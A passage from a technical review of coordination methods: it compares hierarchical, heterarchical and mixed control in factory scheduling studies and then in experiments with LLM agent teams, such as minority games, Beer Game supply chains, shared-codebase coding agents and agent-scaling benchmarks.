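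Every 20 time units, a switching mechanism counted the jobs planned for each machine. If any machine had more than four, the mechanism moved two places along the ranking toward more reactive modes. If every machine had fewer than four, it moved two places toward modes with a shorter makespan. Before each switch, the regulator drew a random number between 0 and 1 and blocked the switch if the number was above 0.9.

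| Control | Makespan (time units) |
|---|---|
| One mode throughout | 607 |
| Free switching, mean of 30 runs | 509.40 |
| Switching with the regulator, mean of 30 runs | 473.76 |

The regulator reduced the mean makespan by 7%, and Jimenez and colleagues concluded that such a mechanism is needed, but the evidence is weak. The *p*-value was 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The reported statistics imply that individual runs typically differed from their mean by about 69 time units, and that the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 71 time units.

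It is also unclear how the regulator could have stabilized the system. With a threshold of 0.9 and a uniform random draw, it blocks only about one switch in ten. A run of 500 time units has about 25 checks, so the regulator would have blocked two or three switches at most. Blocking a single switch early could change the rest of the run, but that would show that the cell is sensitive to small changes, not that the regulator stabilizes it.

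Jimenez and colleagues expected the jobs to change their intentions less often with the regulator, but acknowledged that the experiment hadn't confirmed this. The experiment also didn't show that constant switching causes nervousness in the cell. A better test would try several thresholds, such as 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and count the changes of intention at each. It would also include a regulator that simply checks less often, to find out whether randomness matters.

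The difference between switching and a single mode is larger, at 16% without the regulator. But Jimenez and colleagues don't say whether 607 was the best makespan among the 128 modes, so a well-chosen fixed mode might have done better.

### Do LLM agents herd?

The case of the ten jobs closely resembles the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), eleven LLM agents played this game for 100 rounds. Some used Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest used the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw which side had won the last three rounds, but not the others' current choices. Winners gained one point and losers lost one.

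The researchers measured volatility, which is 1 if every agent flips a coin and higher if agents crowd together. The coin-flip payoff below is calculated, and the other figures come from the experiment.

| Players | Volatility | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven coin flippers | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| Eleven Flash-Lite agents | 1.00 | −0.26 |
| Six Pro and five Flash-Lite agents | 1.60 | Pro −0.46, Flash-Lite −0.13 |
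| Eleven Pro agents | 2.59 | −0.40 |

The Flash-Lite agents did about as well as coin flips, and the Pro agents did considerably worse. The Pro agents' volatility of 2.59 means a typical split of roughly eight to three, compared with seven to four for coin flips. The Pro agents tended to draw the same conclusion from the same history, so they ended up on the crowded side together.

Chong and colleagues then gave each agent a private random number that it could use or ignore. With six Pro agents, volatility fell from 1.60 to 1.06, but the agents barely used the number to randomize their choices. Pro's choices matched the obvious rule (pick side A if the number is below one half) in only 58% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The experiment was a pilot with one pair of models and one to three runs per condition, so the exact figures could easily change.

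*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) studied groups of three or four agents that each decided whether to request one unit of a limited resource. With four agents and two units, total requests exceeded the supply in 72.5% of rounds for larger models and 53.8% for smaller ones, compared with an expected 31.25% if each agent had decided by coin flip.

This is evidence of overload, but not necessarily of herding. Nearly half of the agents in the study belonged to a group that made requests in about 85% of rounds. Such agents overload a resource because they rarely change their behavior, which is the opposite of nervousness. The instructions also mattered a lot. With three agents and one unit, agents told to be optimistic caused overload in 89% of rounds, compared with 25% for agents told to be cautious. Mori and Johnson also caution that conditions other than size differed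 between their large and small models.

Both studies suggest that an ordinary program should make the random draw. Mori and Johnson found that randomly reversing an agent's final decision kept behavior more varied than raising the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. In a fleet, an agent could propose moving to another test server, and the program could randomly decide whether it moves now or waits. The program could also use the gap between the queues to calculate the right probability.

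Ordinary software can also apply feedback. *HiveMind* (2026) places a program between LLM agents and the company that runs their model. By default, the program gradually raises the limit on simultaneous requests and halves it when responses take longer than about two seconds. If the service fails, the program stops sending requests and lowers the limit, so that the agents don't all resume at once when the service recovers.

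### Overreaction in a supply chain

The Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, shows how delays turn reasonable decisions into large swings. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much beer to order from the next company up the chain. Deliveries typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Players who run short tend to order more, forget what is already on its way, and end up with far too much. A small change in demand grows at each step up the chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

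In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to LLM agents and ran the same 25-week game 30 times for each model. Average costs were 77% lower than those of student teams with Qwen-3 4B and 33% lower with GPT-5 mini. But costs varied widely between runs, even though customer demand was identical. The standard deviation was 26% of the mean for Qwen-3 4B, 45% for GPT-5 mini and 52% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average.

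With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders varied little from run to run, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The variation also grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. It resembles chaos in that small early differences lead to very different results, but it isn't proof of chaos, because the agents also add new randomness every week.

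To reduce random noise in the models' answers, Long and colleagues had agents sample 10 or 100 answers and use the most common one, but the orders remained just as unstable. They attribute this to systematic errors, such as overreacting to a backlog or ignoring beer already on order. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) also cites evidence that LLM agents don't fully count outstanding orders, and a study in which negotiation between agents reduced the bullwhip effect.

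Limiting how strongly agents could react did help. A budget that capped each agent's orders reduced total costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen-3 4B. In the earlier example, the budget keeps drilling from responding to a change of 10 parts with a change of 12. Training the agents on the costs of the whole chain worked even better.

An orchestrator that starts more agents whenever its backlog grows could make the same mistake. If new agents spend their first hour reading the project, the backlog keeps growing during that hour, and the orchestrator may start several times as many agents as it needs. It should count the agents it has already started before it starts more.

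### How often should an agent replan?

Even a single LLM agent can change its plan too often. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model search a graph and play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They varied how often the model wrote a new plan, from every step to never, and it performed best at intermediate frequencies. In the graph search, the agent that planned at every step retraced its path the most.

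Their explanation is that the harm from replanning depends on how often an agent replans and how bad the plans are:

instability cost = constant × planning frequency × (1 − average plan quality)

The researchers didn't measure plan quality for this formula, so it is a hypothesis. It could explain why *PilotRL* (2025) found the opposite with a smaller Llama model specially trained in planning. That agent did best when it updated its plan at every step. When it updated only every five steps, its success rate dropped by about 15% and it took longer routes. If its plans were good, frequent updates would mostly have corrected errors.

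An LLM agent's threshold for changing plans should probably depend on how accurate its estimates are. Suppose an agent expects to need 50,000 more tokens to finish its current approach and 40,000 for a new one. If its estimates are often wrong by a factor of two, a new estimate might reverse the apparent saving. Fradkin and Krishnan found that LLM agents can be wrong by much more than that about their own token use, so small estimated gains are a poor reason to switch.

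### Agents that undo each other's work

In a shared codebase, one agent's change of plan can destroy another's work. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents separate requirements that affected the same code. In one set of tests, the agents took turns editing it. When the requirements called for incompatible edits, the second agent overwrote the first agent's work in 23% of handoffs. The first agent's requirement was met in 37% of the runs with overwriting and 73% of the runs without it.

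Showing agents the history of earlier edits made this worse. Overwriting rose from 15% to 30% of handoffs. In runs where each agent had two turns, the share in which an agent redid earlier work rose from 15% to 39%. In the transcripts, agents appeared to compare the other agent's edits with their own requirement and take them for failed attempts. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as existing behavior and built on it. The history also made it easy to restore an old version with a single command.

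Giving each agent a second turn didn't help them converge. With Claude Opus 4.8, the agents met both requirements in 54% of runs after one turn each and in 50% after two, a difference that could be due to chance. The cost rose from 1.18 to 1.88 times that of one agent doing both tasks.

This is the closest evidence of nervousness between LLM agents, but each agent had only two turns, too few to show whether they would ever settle. The tasks were also designed to conflict, and real projects may have far fewer conflicts. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) tested whether changes that worked separately still worked together. Agents interfered with each other in 97% of runs on specially constructed tasks, but in only one of 834 runs on pairs of changes from a real project. Developers had already reviewed and accepted those changes, which may have removed most conflicts.

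One possible remedy is to record the reason for each edit. If the history shows only what changed, the next agent has to guess why. With a note such as "needed for the compact output option", it would at least know that the edit meets someone else's requirement. The software could also require an agent to get approval before removing another agent's recent work.

### How to measure nervousness in a fleet

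There is little direct evidence on whether large fleets of LLM agents become nervous. Agents in the minority game have no work to lose when they change plans. The Beer Game has four agents, the coding experiments have two, and the planning experiments have one. None of these tests whether fifty or more agents working on a real project keep changing plans in reaction to each other.

An experiment could settle this. Each agent would record its current intention, such as which module it will change and which test server it will use. Once the fleet was working steadily, the researchers would remove one test server, then count how often agents changed their intentions over the following hours and how many tokens they spent on abandoned work. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) already reports similar measures for LLM agents that control robots or simulated bodies, including how much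 plans change and how long agents wait for each other.

Some changes would be justified, because agents using the lost server have to go elsewhere. To separate these from nervousness, the researchers could repeat the test with agents that see the loss of the server but not each other's later moves. Any extra changes in the normal fleet would then come from agents reacting to one another. Repeating both versions with 10, 50 and 200 agents, and with queue information that is one second or five minutes old, would show whether larger fleets and older information make nervousness worse.

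The same set-up could test the remedies by comparing free switching against a threshold, a random draw, and both together. The main measure should be how long the whole project takes, because a fleet that never changes its plans would have no nervousness but might be delayed by waiting for the missing server.

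## Combining a central plan with local freedom

A central plan can stop agents from endlessly reacting to each other. If a scheduler has already divided ten jobs between two mills, the jobs don't need to keep switching queues. But a plan goes out of date when a machine breaks down or a job takes longer than expected, and agents that follow it anyway may do worse than agents with no plan. Factory researchers have tried making only part of the plan binding, suspending it after a disturbance, and switching between many settings of the control system.

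### The case for hierarchy and the case for heterarchy

Hierarchy does best when nothing goes wrong, because a planner that sees every order can find combinations that no single order's agent would look for. Leitão and Restivo (2005), in *Experimental Validation of ADACOR Holonic Control System*, compared two versions of the same control software in a laboratory cell that made parts for boxes and ashtrays. One version had supervisors that calculated schedules, while the other left orders and machines to negotiate everything. With 18 orders, parts took 15% longer on average to get through the plant without supervisors. The supervisors also made production far more predictable. A measure of how much the machines' workloads varied from run to run was 0.2 with supervisors and 42.0 without.

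The advantage of planning grew with the amount of work. Leitão and Restivo (2005), in *Implementation and Validation of a Holonic Manufacturing Control System*, repeated the comparison with 6, 12, 18 and 24 orders. They fitted straight lines to the average lead time, which is how long a part takes to get through the plant. With *n* orders, the lines were:

hierarchical lead time = 165.9 + 9.4*n*

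heterarchical lead time = 160.2 + 13.2*n*

Lead times under heterarchical control were about 8% longer with 6 orders and 22% longer with 24, presumably because orders interfere with each other more often when there are more of them.

The first argument for heterarchy is about information. *A proposed structure for distributed shopfloor control* argues that hierarchical control is limited by the breadth, quantity and timeliness of the information a central planner needs. After a breakdown, a supervisor has to receive the news, calculate a new schedule and send it out, while two neighboring agents can agree on a detour immediately. Heterarchy also has no single unit whose failure stops all the others. And hierarchy is only predictable when there are few disturbances. When Leitão and Restivo made one machine unreliable, their measure of variation rose to 58.6 with supervisors, not far below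 the 66.9 without them.

*Invariant-Based Production Control Reviewed* (Blunck and Bendul, 2015) gives the usual rule of thumb that hierarchy suits calm plants with few alternative routes, while heterarchy suits turbulent plants with many. *A switching mechanism framework for optimal coupling* (Jimenez, Bekrar and colleagues, 2016) notes how hard it is to demonstrate that heterarchy will achieve even a minimum level of performance, which is a drawback for anyone who has to promise delivery dates.

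### Making only part of the plan binding

An invariant is a condition that a higher unit sets and that local decisions may not violate. The agents decide everything else. The term comes from computer science, where it means a property that stays the same while a program transforms its data. Bongaerts and colleagues applied the idea to factories to work out which decisions each unit needs to make and to guarantee some aspects of performance. For a scheduler, an invariant is a relaxed plan, which keeps only some of the full plan's choices of machine and sequence.

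Suppose the workshop has to make brackets, housings and covers, in that order of urgency. Each job goes through the saw, the mill and the drill.

| Job | Saw | Mill | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Housings | 3 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Covers | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |

In the central plan, every machine takes the jobs in order of urgency. The brackets are due to finish at hour 4 and the last job at hour 9, but the metal for the brackets arrives three hours late. If the plan isn't binding, each idle machine takes the most urgent job that has reached it.

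| Binding part of the plan | Brackets finish | Last job finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence on every machine | Hour 7 | Hour 12 |
| Sequence on the mill only | Hour 7 | Hour 11 |
| Nothing | Hour 8 | Hour 10 |

If the sequence is binding everywhere, the saw stands idle for three hours. If it is binding only on the mill, the saw cuts the housings in the meantime, while the mill stays free for the brackets. With no binding sequence, the mill starts the housings at hour 3 and is still busy when the brackets arrive an hour later. If a customer needs the brackets by hour 7, fixing the sequence on the mill alone is best. It meets the date, and the batch finishes an hour earlier than under the full plan, though an hour later than with complete freedom.

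A relaxed plan can also lead to deadlock. Suppose the covers need drilling before milling, while the housings need milling before drilling. The planner has set the mill to take the covers first. If the drill's agent then reserves its next slot for the housings, the covers can't be drilled until the housings have been, and the housings can't be milled until the covers have been.

Blunck and Bendul prove that two conditions together prevent this. An agent may claim a place in a machine's sequence only when all the work that must come before its own is finished, and it may not claim a place ahead of work that has already started. Under the first condition, the housings couldn't claim the drill until they had been through the mill. Any rule that picks the next job from those already waiting meets both conditions. Advance reservations, such as those ants make in a D-MAS, break the first condition,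 so a system that uses them needs some other protection.

### A test of invariants on 393 problems

According to Blunck and Bendul, nobody had measured how well invariants work before they did so in 2015. They took 393 standard scheduling problems and treated each one as follows:

1. **Plan.** A commercial solver searched for up to 20 minutes for the schedule with the shortest makespan.
2. **Relax.** The researchers picked a share of the operations at random and freed them from the plan. In one version, an operation lost only its place in the sequence. In the other, it also lost its assigned machine.
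3. **Run.** A simulation carried out the work, with durations that varied randomly around the planned ones. Agents filled the gaps in the plan with simple rules, such as choosing the machine that would finish soonest.

Blunck and Bendul found that mixtures of central and local control consistently did worse than either a full plan or no plan, although Zambrano Rey and others had expected some mixture to beat both. The worst results came when between a quarter and a half of the operations were free of the plan. Complete freedom eventually beat the full plan on problems where many machines could do each operation.

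They attribute this to having chosen the free operations at random. When one free operation departs from the plan, it disturbs neighboring operations that must still follow the plan and can't adapt. They suggest freeing whole groups of related decisions instead, such as all the choices among interchangeable machines. In the bracket example, the agents controlled the whole sequence on the saw and the drill, so neither machine had a mix of planned and free operations.

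They didn't test this suggestion, so their results are evidence against freeing isolated decisions but provide little evidence about an invariant that a planner has chosen for a reason. They also never revised the central plan during a run, which put every version that relied on it at a disadvantage.

### How ADACOR shifts authority after a disturbance

ADACOR leaves the whole plan in place until something goes wrong, then lets the agents near the problem depart from it. Cantamessa (1997), in *Hierarchical and heterarchical behaviour in agent-based manufacturing systems*, had already proposed building hierarchical behavior into the agents themselves, so that the structure could change as they did. Leitão and Restivo's article *ADACOR* sets out when authority should move and when it should return. If the workshop used these rules, a mill breakdown would go like this:

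1. **Trigger.** The mill's agent diagnoses the fault and tries to recover by itself. If it can't, it raises its own autonomy and estimates how long the recovery will take, for example two hours.
2. **Spread.** The agent leaves a digital scent, modeled on ants' pheromones, with neighboring supervisors. The longer the expected recovery, the stronger the scent. Agents under those supervisors detect it and raise their own autonomy according to its strength. The scent gets weaker with each level of supervisors it passes through, so distant parts of the factory react less.
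3. **Local control.** Orders hold auctions and deal directly with the machines. The supervisor can keep proposing schedules, but the machines' agents will probably reject them.
4. **Return.** After two hours, the agents check for the scent. If it is still there, they wait for another two hours. Once the mill has recovered, its agent stops renewing the scent, and the others lower their autonomy when it fades.
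5. **Resynchronization.** The supervisor takes account of the agendas that the machines have built up in the meantime and issues a new schedule, which the agents again accept.

Leitão and Restivo consider a short waiting period in the fourth step better for stability, but a short one is more likely to run out before the recovery is complete. They want agents to adjust the period by learning from past breakdowns.

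An agent's autonomy could take many values, which would make the shift more gradual but the decisions slower and more complicated. The prototype used only two, low and high, so its tests show the effect of switching between following the supervisor and ignoring it, but not of intermediate levels.

### What the ADACOR tests found

The laboratory comparison of hierarchical and heterarchical control also included ADACOR. In the failure scenarios, a turning machine had a 25% chance of failing. Each failure destroyed the part and stopped the machine for 60 seconds. The table shows each system's throughput, meaning parts produced per unit of time, and how much it lost compared with its own result without failures.

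| Scenario | Hierarchical | Heterarchical | ADACOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 49.4 | 46.0 | 49.4 |
| One unreliable machine | 44.7 (−9.5%) | 42.8 (−7.0%) | 46.6 (−5.6%) |
| Two unreliable machines | 40.5 (−18.0%) | 40.8 (−11.3%) | 43.0 (−12.9%) |

Without failures, ADACOR behaves exactly like the hierarchy. With failures, it produced 4% to 5% more than the better of hierarchical and heterarchical control. When two machines were unreliable, heterarchical control lost a slightly smaller share of its output, but its output was lower to begin with, and the loss brought it only roughly level with the hierarchy.

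The comparison is fairer than many because all three systems used the same software and the same orders. Leitão and Restivo also found that when a supervisor broke down or left the system, the other holons carried out the production plan another way.

However, each figure is an average of only six runs, and all the failures took place in two virtual cells that the researchers had added to the real one to give orders alternative routes.

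The fitted lines for lead time are another reason for caution. With *n* as the number of orders, ADACOR's line was 165.9 + 9.4*n* without failures and 202.9 + 6.9*n* with one unreliable machine. Above about 15 orders, the second line is lower than the first, which would mean that breakdowns speed up production. That is implausible, so the lines are a poor guide to how a larger plant would perform.

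### ADACOR2 and its many configurations

In *Behavioural validation of the ADACOR2 Self-organized Holonic Multi-Agent Manufacturing System*, Barbosa, Leitão and colleagues describe ADACOR's two states as both a strength and a limitation. In ADACOR's successor, ADACOR2, each holon can change how it makes decisions, and the holons together can change who works with whom. Small disturbances are supposed to trigger the first kind of change and large ones the second. Each holon also has a nervousness controller.

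Barbosa and colleagues tested only changes in how holons make decisions, using a simulation of the assembly cell in Valenciennes. To choose a machine, each order's agent could switch between asking for bids and following signals of attraction like those in Zambrano Rey's tests. In the scenarios with disturbances, one machine broke down for 60 seconds after every fourth job.

Over 30 runs of each scenario, ADACOR2 had the shortest makespan when there were breakdowns. Relative to each method's own undisturbed result, breakdowns slowed heterarchical control the least and hierarchical control the most.

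ADACOR2 reduced the makespan by an average of 91 seconds in one scenario, 23 in another and 15 in a third. Barbosa and colleagues don't specify which of the three rival systems these savings are measured against, so how much ADACOR2 improves on ADACOR is unclear. They suggest that the savings shrank because they hadn't adjusted the agents' settings to each scenario, and because congestion leaves agents with fewer options. Congestion seems a likely cause in the 23-second scenario, which had the same products as the 91-second one but only four shuttles instead of ten. Zambrano Rey similarly found that the choice of machine hardly mattered once the same cell was full.

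### Choosing among operating modes

Some designs let the control system change the degree of hierarchy during production by switching operating modes. For example, the scheduler might choose every machine in one mode while products choose their own routes, and in another mode the products might make both choices.

In ORCA-FMS, one of the first formal designs of this kind, a global optimizer controls a set of local ones. When a disturbance makes the schedule impossible to follow, the affected jobs switch to local decision-making one after another. This makes the switch easy to coordinate, but nobody can predict the resulting mix of central and local control. Derigent and colleagues also point out that ORCA-FMS cannot switch back. After enough disturbances, a long production run would presumably have little central control left. A design that Borangiu and others published in 2015 can switch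 in both directions.

In POLLUX, the higher level can widen or narrow what the lower holons are allowed to decide, which gives the system many possible modes. Before switching, it simulates several of them and chooses one that performs better in simulation than the others, whereas ADACOR's response to a disturbance is fixed. POLLUX's results therefore depend on how accurate the simulation is.

Jimenez and colleagues divide mode switching into deciding when to switch, choosing the new mode, and getting all the agents to work in it. An agent can trigger a switch when it can't meet its own objective. This is quick, but the change may be too small for a major disruption. A supervisor with a view of the whole factory can order a larger change, but needs so much computing time that it may detect the problem late. Getting the agents into the new mode is hard because they already have intentions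 based on the old one.

In an emulation of a real manufacturing system, Jimenez and colleagues found that switching improved the response to disruptions. They also cite an earlier study of one manufacturing case, in which mixtures that changed over time tended to outperform fixed ones.

Frequent switching brings back nervousness, which thresholds and random draws can reduce. Derigent and colleagues add that a system may switch when it would have recovered without switching, and that researchers have hardly investigated the overhead of switching. A simulation in which agents change modes instantly and with no overhead will make switching look better than it is.

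### Central planning against self-organizing production

*Agent-Based Self-Organization versus Central Production Planning* (Munkelt and Krockert, 2018) compares a central planner with agents in a simulated factory that makes two kinds of wooden toy truck. The factory has two cutting machines, a drill and two assembly units. Orders arrive at random, and each truck requires 20 operations.

The central planner follows methods from commercial planning software. It works backward from each due date and recalculates the whole plan once a day. The self-organizing version uses bidding and gives priority to the operations with the least time to spare. A machine rejects work it couldn't start within an hour and has the agent try again 45 minutes later, so the system doesn't plan in detail far ahead.

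| Average time from order to due date | Variation in processing times | Central planner: on time | Agents: on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 48 hours | 20% | 14% | 100% |
| 48 hours | 40% | 0% | 94% |

Under the easiest conditions, the central planner was more efficient. Its products took an average of four hours to make, compared with eight for the agents, and there were fewer half-finished parts at any one time. Under the tighter deadline, the agents finished about 10% more products and delivered them on time.

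Munkelt and Krockert attribute the planner's poor results to its slow response, because a new order has to wait for the next planning run. But planning every eight hours instead of every 24 didn't help. The poor results may partly be due to when work starts. The planner starts work as late as the due date allows, which leaves little room for delays, while the agents start as early as possible. With the 48-hour deadline and 20% variation, the planner's latest product was only about six and a half hours late, whereas the agents finished some products a full day early. A planner with a safety margin of a few hours might have done much better.

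A follow-up paper, *An Approach to a Self-organizing Production* (Munkelt and Krockert, 2020), partly addresses this by making the agents wait before starting an order. Production began only when the time left before the order's deadline had fallen to a cautious estimate, based on earlier runs, of how long such an order takes. The agents still delivered everything on time with 20% variation. Their lead times fell almost to the central planner's level, and their stocks were lower than the planner's. However, their lead times remained less predictable, with a spread more than twice as wide as the planner's.

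Munkelt and Krockert conclude in their 2020 article that the best solution would be to combine rough central planning with self-organization. They didn't test that combination and named it as future work in both articles. Their delayed start is probably the closest they came to it. It works like an invariant, because it fixes the earliest time an order may start and lets the agents choose the machine and sequence.

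### How much weight the tests can bear

The comparisons use such different central planners that their results can't simply be added together.

| Test | Setting | Runs | Central planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leitão and Restivo, 18 orders | Laboratory cell with two virtual cells | 6 per scenario | Supervisors in the same software |
| Blunck and Bendul | Simulation of 393 standard problems | Many problems, with random durations | One plan, never revised |
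| Barbosa and colleagues | Simulation of a laboratory cell | 30 per scenario | Optimized schedule, slow to recalculate |
| Munkelt and Krockert, 2018 | Simulation of a toy factory | 1 per combination of settings | New plan every 8 or 24 hours |

The most consistent finding in these studies is that central plans lose more performance than local decisions do when conditions change. How much more depends heavily on how quickly the planner can respond. A planner that runs only once a day will perform poorly in a factory where orders arrive all day. Zambrano Rey's supervisor could plan a small order within seconds, so a central planner in a small cell could replan after every breakdown and every new order. A test that included such a planner would show whether local freedom still helps when planning is fast, or only makes up for slow planning.

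Researchers also tend to test their own designs. Leitão is an author of the ADACOR tests, the ADACOR2 test and the article by Jimenez and colleagues, all of which favor changing the degree of hierarchy during production. Blunck and Bendul tested an idea that other people had proposed, and only they found that mixing central planning with local freedom made things worse. Their independence may not explain that result, since random relaxation is an unusually crude way to mix the two. It would still be worth having a team with no stake in ADACOR repeat its tests.

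Evidence from real factories is scarcer. Leitao and Barbosa report that a system based on ADACOR's principles at Volkswagen's Autoeuropa plant reduced the number of cars with defects by 10% and inspection time by 50%. That system linked quality control with process control. The results suggest that the general approach can be useful in a large plant, but they don't show that moving authority between supervisors and machines caused the improvements.

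### Predictions for an LLM agent fleet

These findings suggest that an orchestrator's plan should help most when tasks are predictable and compete for the same resources, and less as tasks become harder to predict. In the toy factory, variation of 20% ruined a tight daily plan, and Fradkin and Krishnan found that LLM agents can misjudge their own token use by far more than that. A plan that gives every agent a start and finish time would therefore soon be wrong, but one that sets only a few task sequences and shared formats could stay valid for much longer.

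Where an orchestrator gives agents freedom should matter as much as how much freedom it gives them. Suppose a fleet is adding a second currency to a company's software. The orchestrator could set the price format, require the database change to come first, and let one agent decide everything inside the invoice module. Blunck and Bendul's results predict trouble if it instead dictates some steps of each agent's work and leaves the steps in between open. An agent that finds a better approach would then still have to follow steps written for the old one.

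ADACOR's rules could help when the orchestrator crashes or loses track of events. For example, if it hasn't responded for five minutes, a monitoring program could let nearby agents reassign their own tasks for the next twenty minutes, and renew that permission only if the fault continues. The monitor should be an ordinary program. LLM agents would probably be bad at estimating recovery times, so a fixed, renewable period seems safer than ADACOR's forecasts. Before the orchestrator resumes control, it would need a current list of what the agents changed so that it doesn't plan from an outdated record.

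An orchestrator could also delay starts, as the toy factory did, by beginning each task only when the remaining time falls to a cautious estimate of how long the task will take, based on records of similar tasks. Less finished work should then go out of date while it waits for review.

The factory tests are least informative about very large fleets and frequent switching. The ADACOR experiments had at most 24 orders, so they can't show at what size an orchestrator becomes the bottleneck. A machine's agent switches modes by changing a number, but an LLM agent has to read new instructions while the old ones remain in its context, and it may keep following the old ones or mix the two. A fleet should therefore probably change its degree of hierarchy less often than the factory simulations suggest.

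## Central and peer coordination tested on LLM agents

A factory needs several machines however it controls them, because a saw can't drill, but an LLM agent can often do a whole task alone. A test of coordination between LLM agents therefore needs a comparison with a single agent, which the factory tests could leave out. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison, and its 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, task and organization.

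### One agent and four kinds of team

| Organization | How it works |
|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and their outputs are joined without any comparison |
| Central | An orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds and checks their results |
| Peer | Three agents debate for three rounds and reach a consensus |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the workers, who can also send each other a limited number of messages |

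Kim and colleagues tested these on six benchmarks: financial analysis, web research, office tasks such as managing email and calendars, software repairs, command-line work, and crafting items in a Minecraft environment. They used three models each from OpenAI (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5). Newer models have since superseded all nine. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, before the team could run it on software repairs and command-line work, so there are 260 combinations instead of 270.

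Every organization was supposed to have the same budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so that a team couldn't win just by doing more reasoning, but the matching seems imperfect. The settings allowed a single agent 10 steps, while three workers under an orchestrator could take 45 between them. Kim and colleagues also report that central teams had about a third as many successes per token as single agents, although the two succeeded about equally often. That would be impossible if both had used the same number of tokens. If the teams did use more, they had an advantage, which makes their losses stronger evidence against teams than they appear and their gains weaker evidence for them.

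### Large gains on finance, large losses on crafting

The table shows a single agent's success rate and the relative difference for each team. For example, +80.8% means that central coordination raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Central | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
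| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Minecraft crafting | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Hybrid teams gained 73.1% on financial analysis and lost 39.1% on crafting, the smallest loss of any team. On command-line work, where a single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time, central coordination reduced success by 19.2% and independent agents made almost no difference. Using a team reduced performance by an average of 0.3% across all benchmarks and kinds of team.

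The agents' transcripts suggest why the results differ so much. To craft a wall from diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into the crafting grid and made the wall. A central team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and none of them had to wait for the others.

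*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) uses a three-step software repair to show how splitting a sequential task among agents uses more tokens. Each step takes 100 tokens, so one agent needs 300. Three agents need two handoffs, and each handoff might take 25 tokens for the message and 20 for the receiver to work out what the sender already knew. The total rises to 390 tokens, and the extra 90 are wasted unless one of the added agents contributes something the first one lacked.

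### The threshold near 45%

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's ability, the number of tools, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. The terms that involve the number of agents amount to:

effect of adding agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

Here *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below its average. The predicted effect of adding agents is zero when *P* is 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, the predicted effect is negative.

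The position of this threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second coefficient is exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

Kim and colleagues call diminishing returns their most robust finding because one coefficient passed both of their stricter statistical checks. But that coefficient only shows that teams tend to do well on tasks where single agents do well. Diminishing returns are measured by a different coefficient, −0.236, whose *p*-value rises to 0.105 in the check that accounts for having only six benchmarks.

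Other evidence supports some kind of threshold. The 45% rule fit 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark for software repairs and command-line work, although each combination had only 20 tasks. Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models, which have since been superseded too, on web research. Single agents succeeded about 35% of the time with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and the best team beat them by 39% and 41% respectively. With GPT-5.2, a single agent succeeded 45% of the time, and the best team beat it by only 7%.

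A low single-agent success rate doesn't guarantee that a team will help, as the loss on command-line work shows. Financial analysis is also both harder for a single agent than crafting and easier to divide, and six benchmarks are too few to tell which difference explains the results. If the threshold is real, better models will push more tasks above it, so the rule should stay valid longer than the current list of tasks on which teams win.

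The whole equation explained only about 37% of the variation in results held back from the fitting (R² = 0.373). An equation with just the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little.

The equation was better at ranking organizations. It correctly predicted the best one for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 20% for a random choice. However, it predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three newer models on web research, and they weren't the best for any.

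### What the error factors measure

Kim and colleagues also report an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for central ones, relative to 1.0 for a single agent. The factor of 17.2 can't mean that independent teams failed 17.2 times as often as single agents, because single agents failed 53.4% of the time, and 17.2 times that is more than 900%.

Task failures rose far less. Kim and colleagues put the increase at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times. The average success rates in the paper give similar or smaller ratios:

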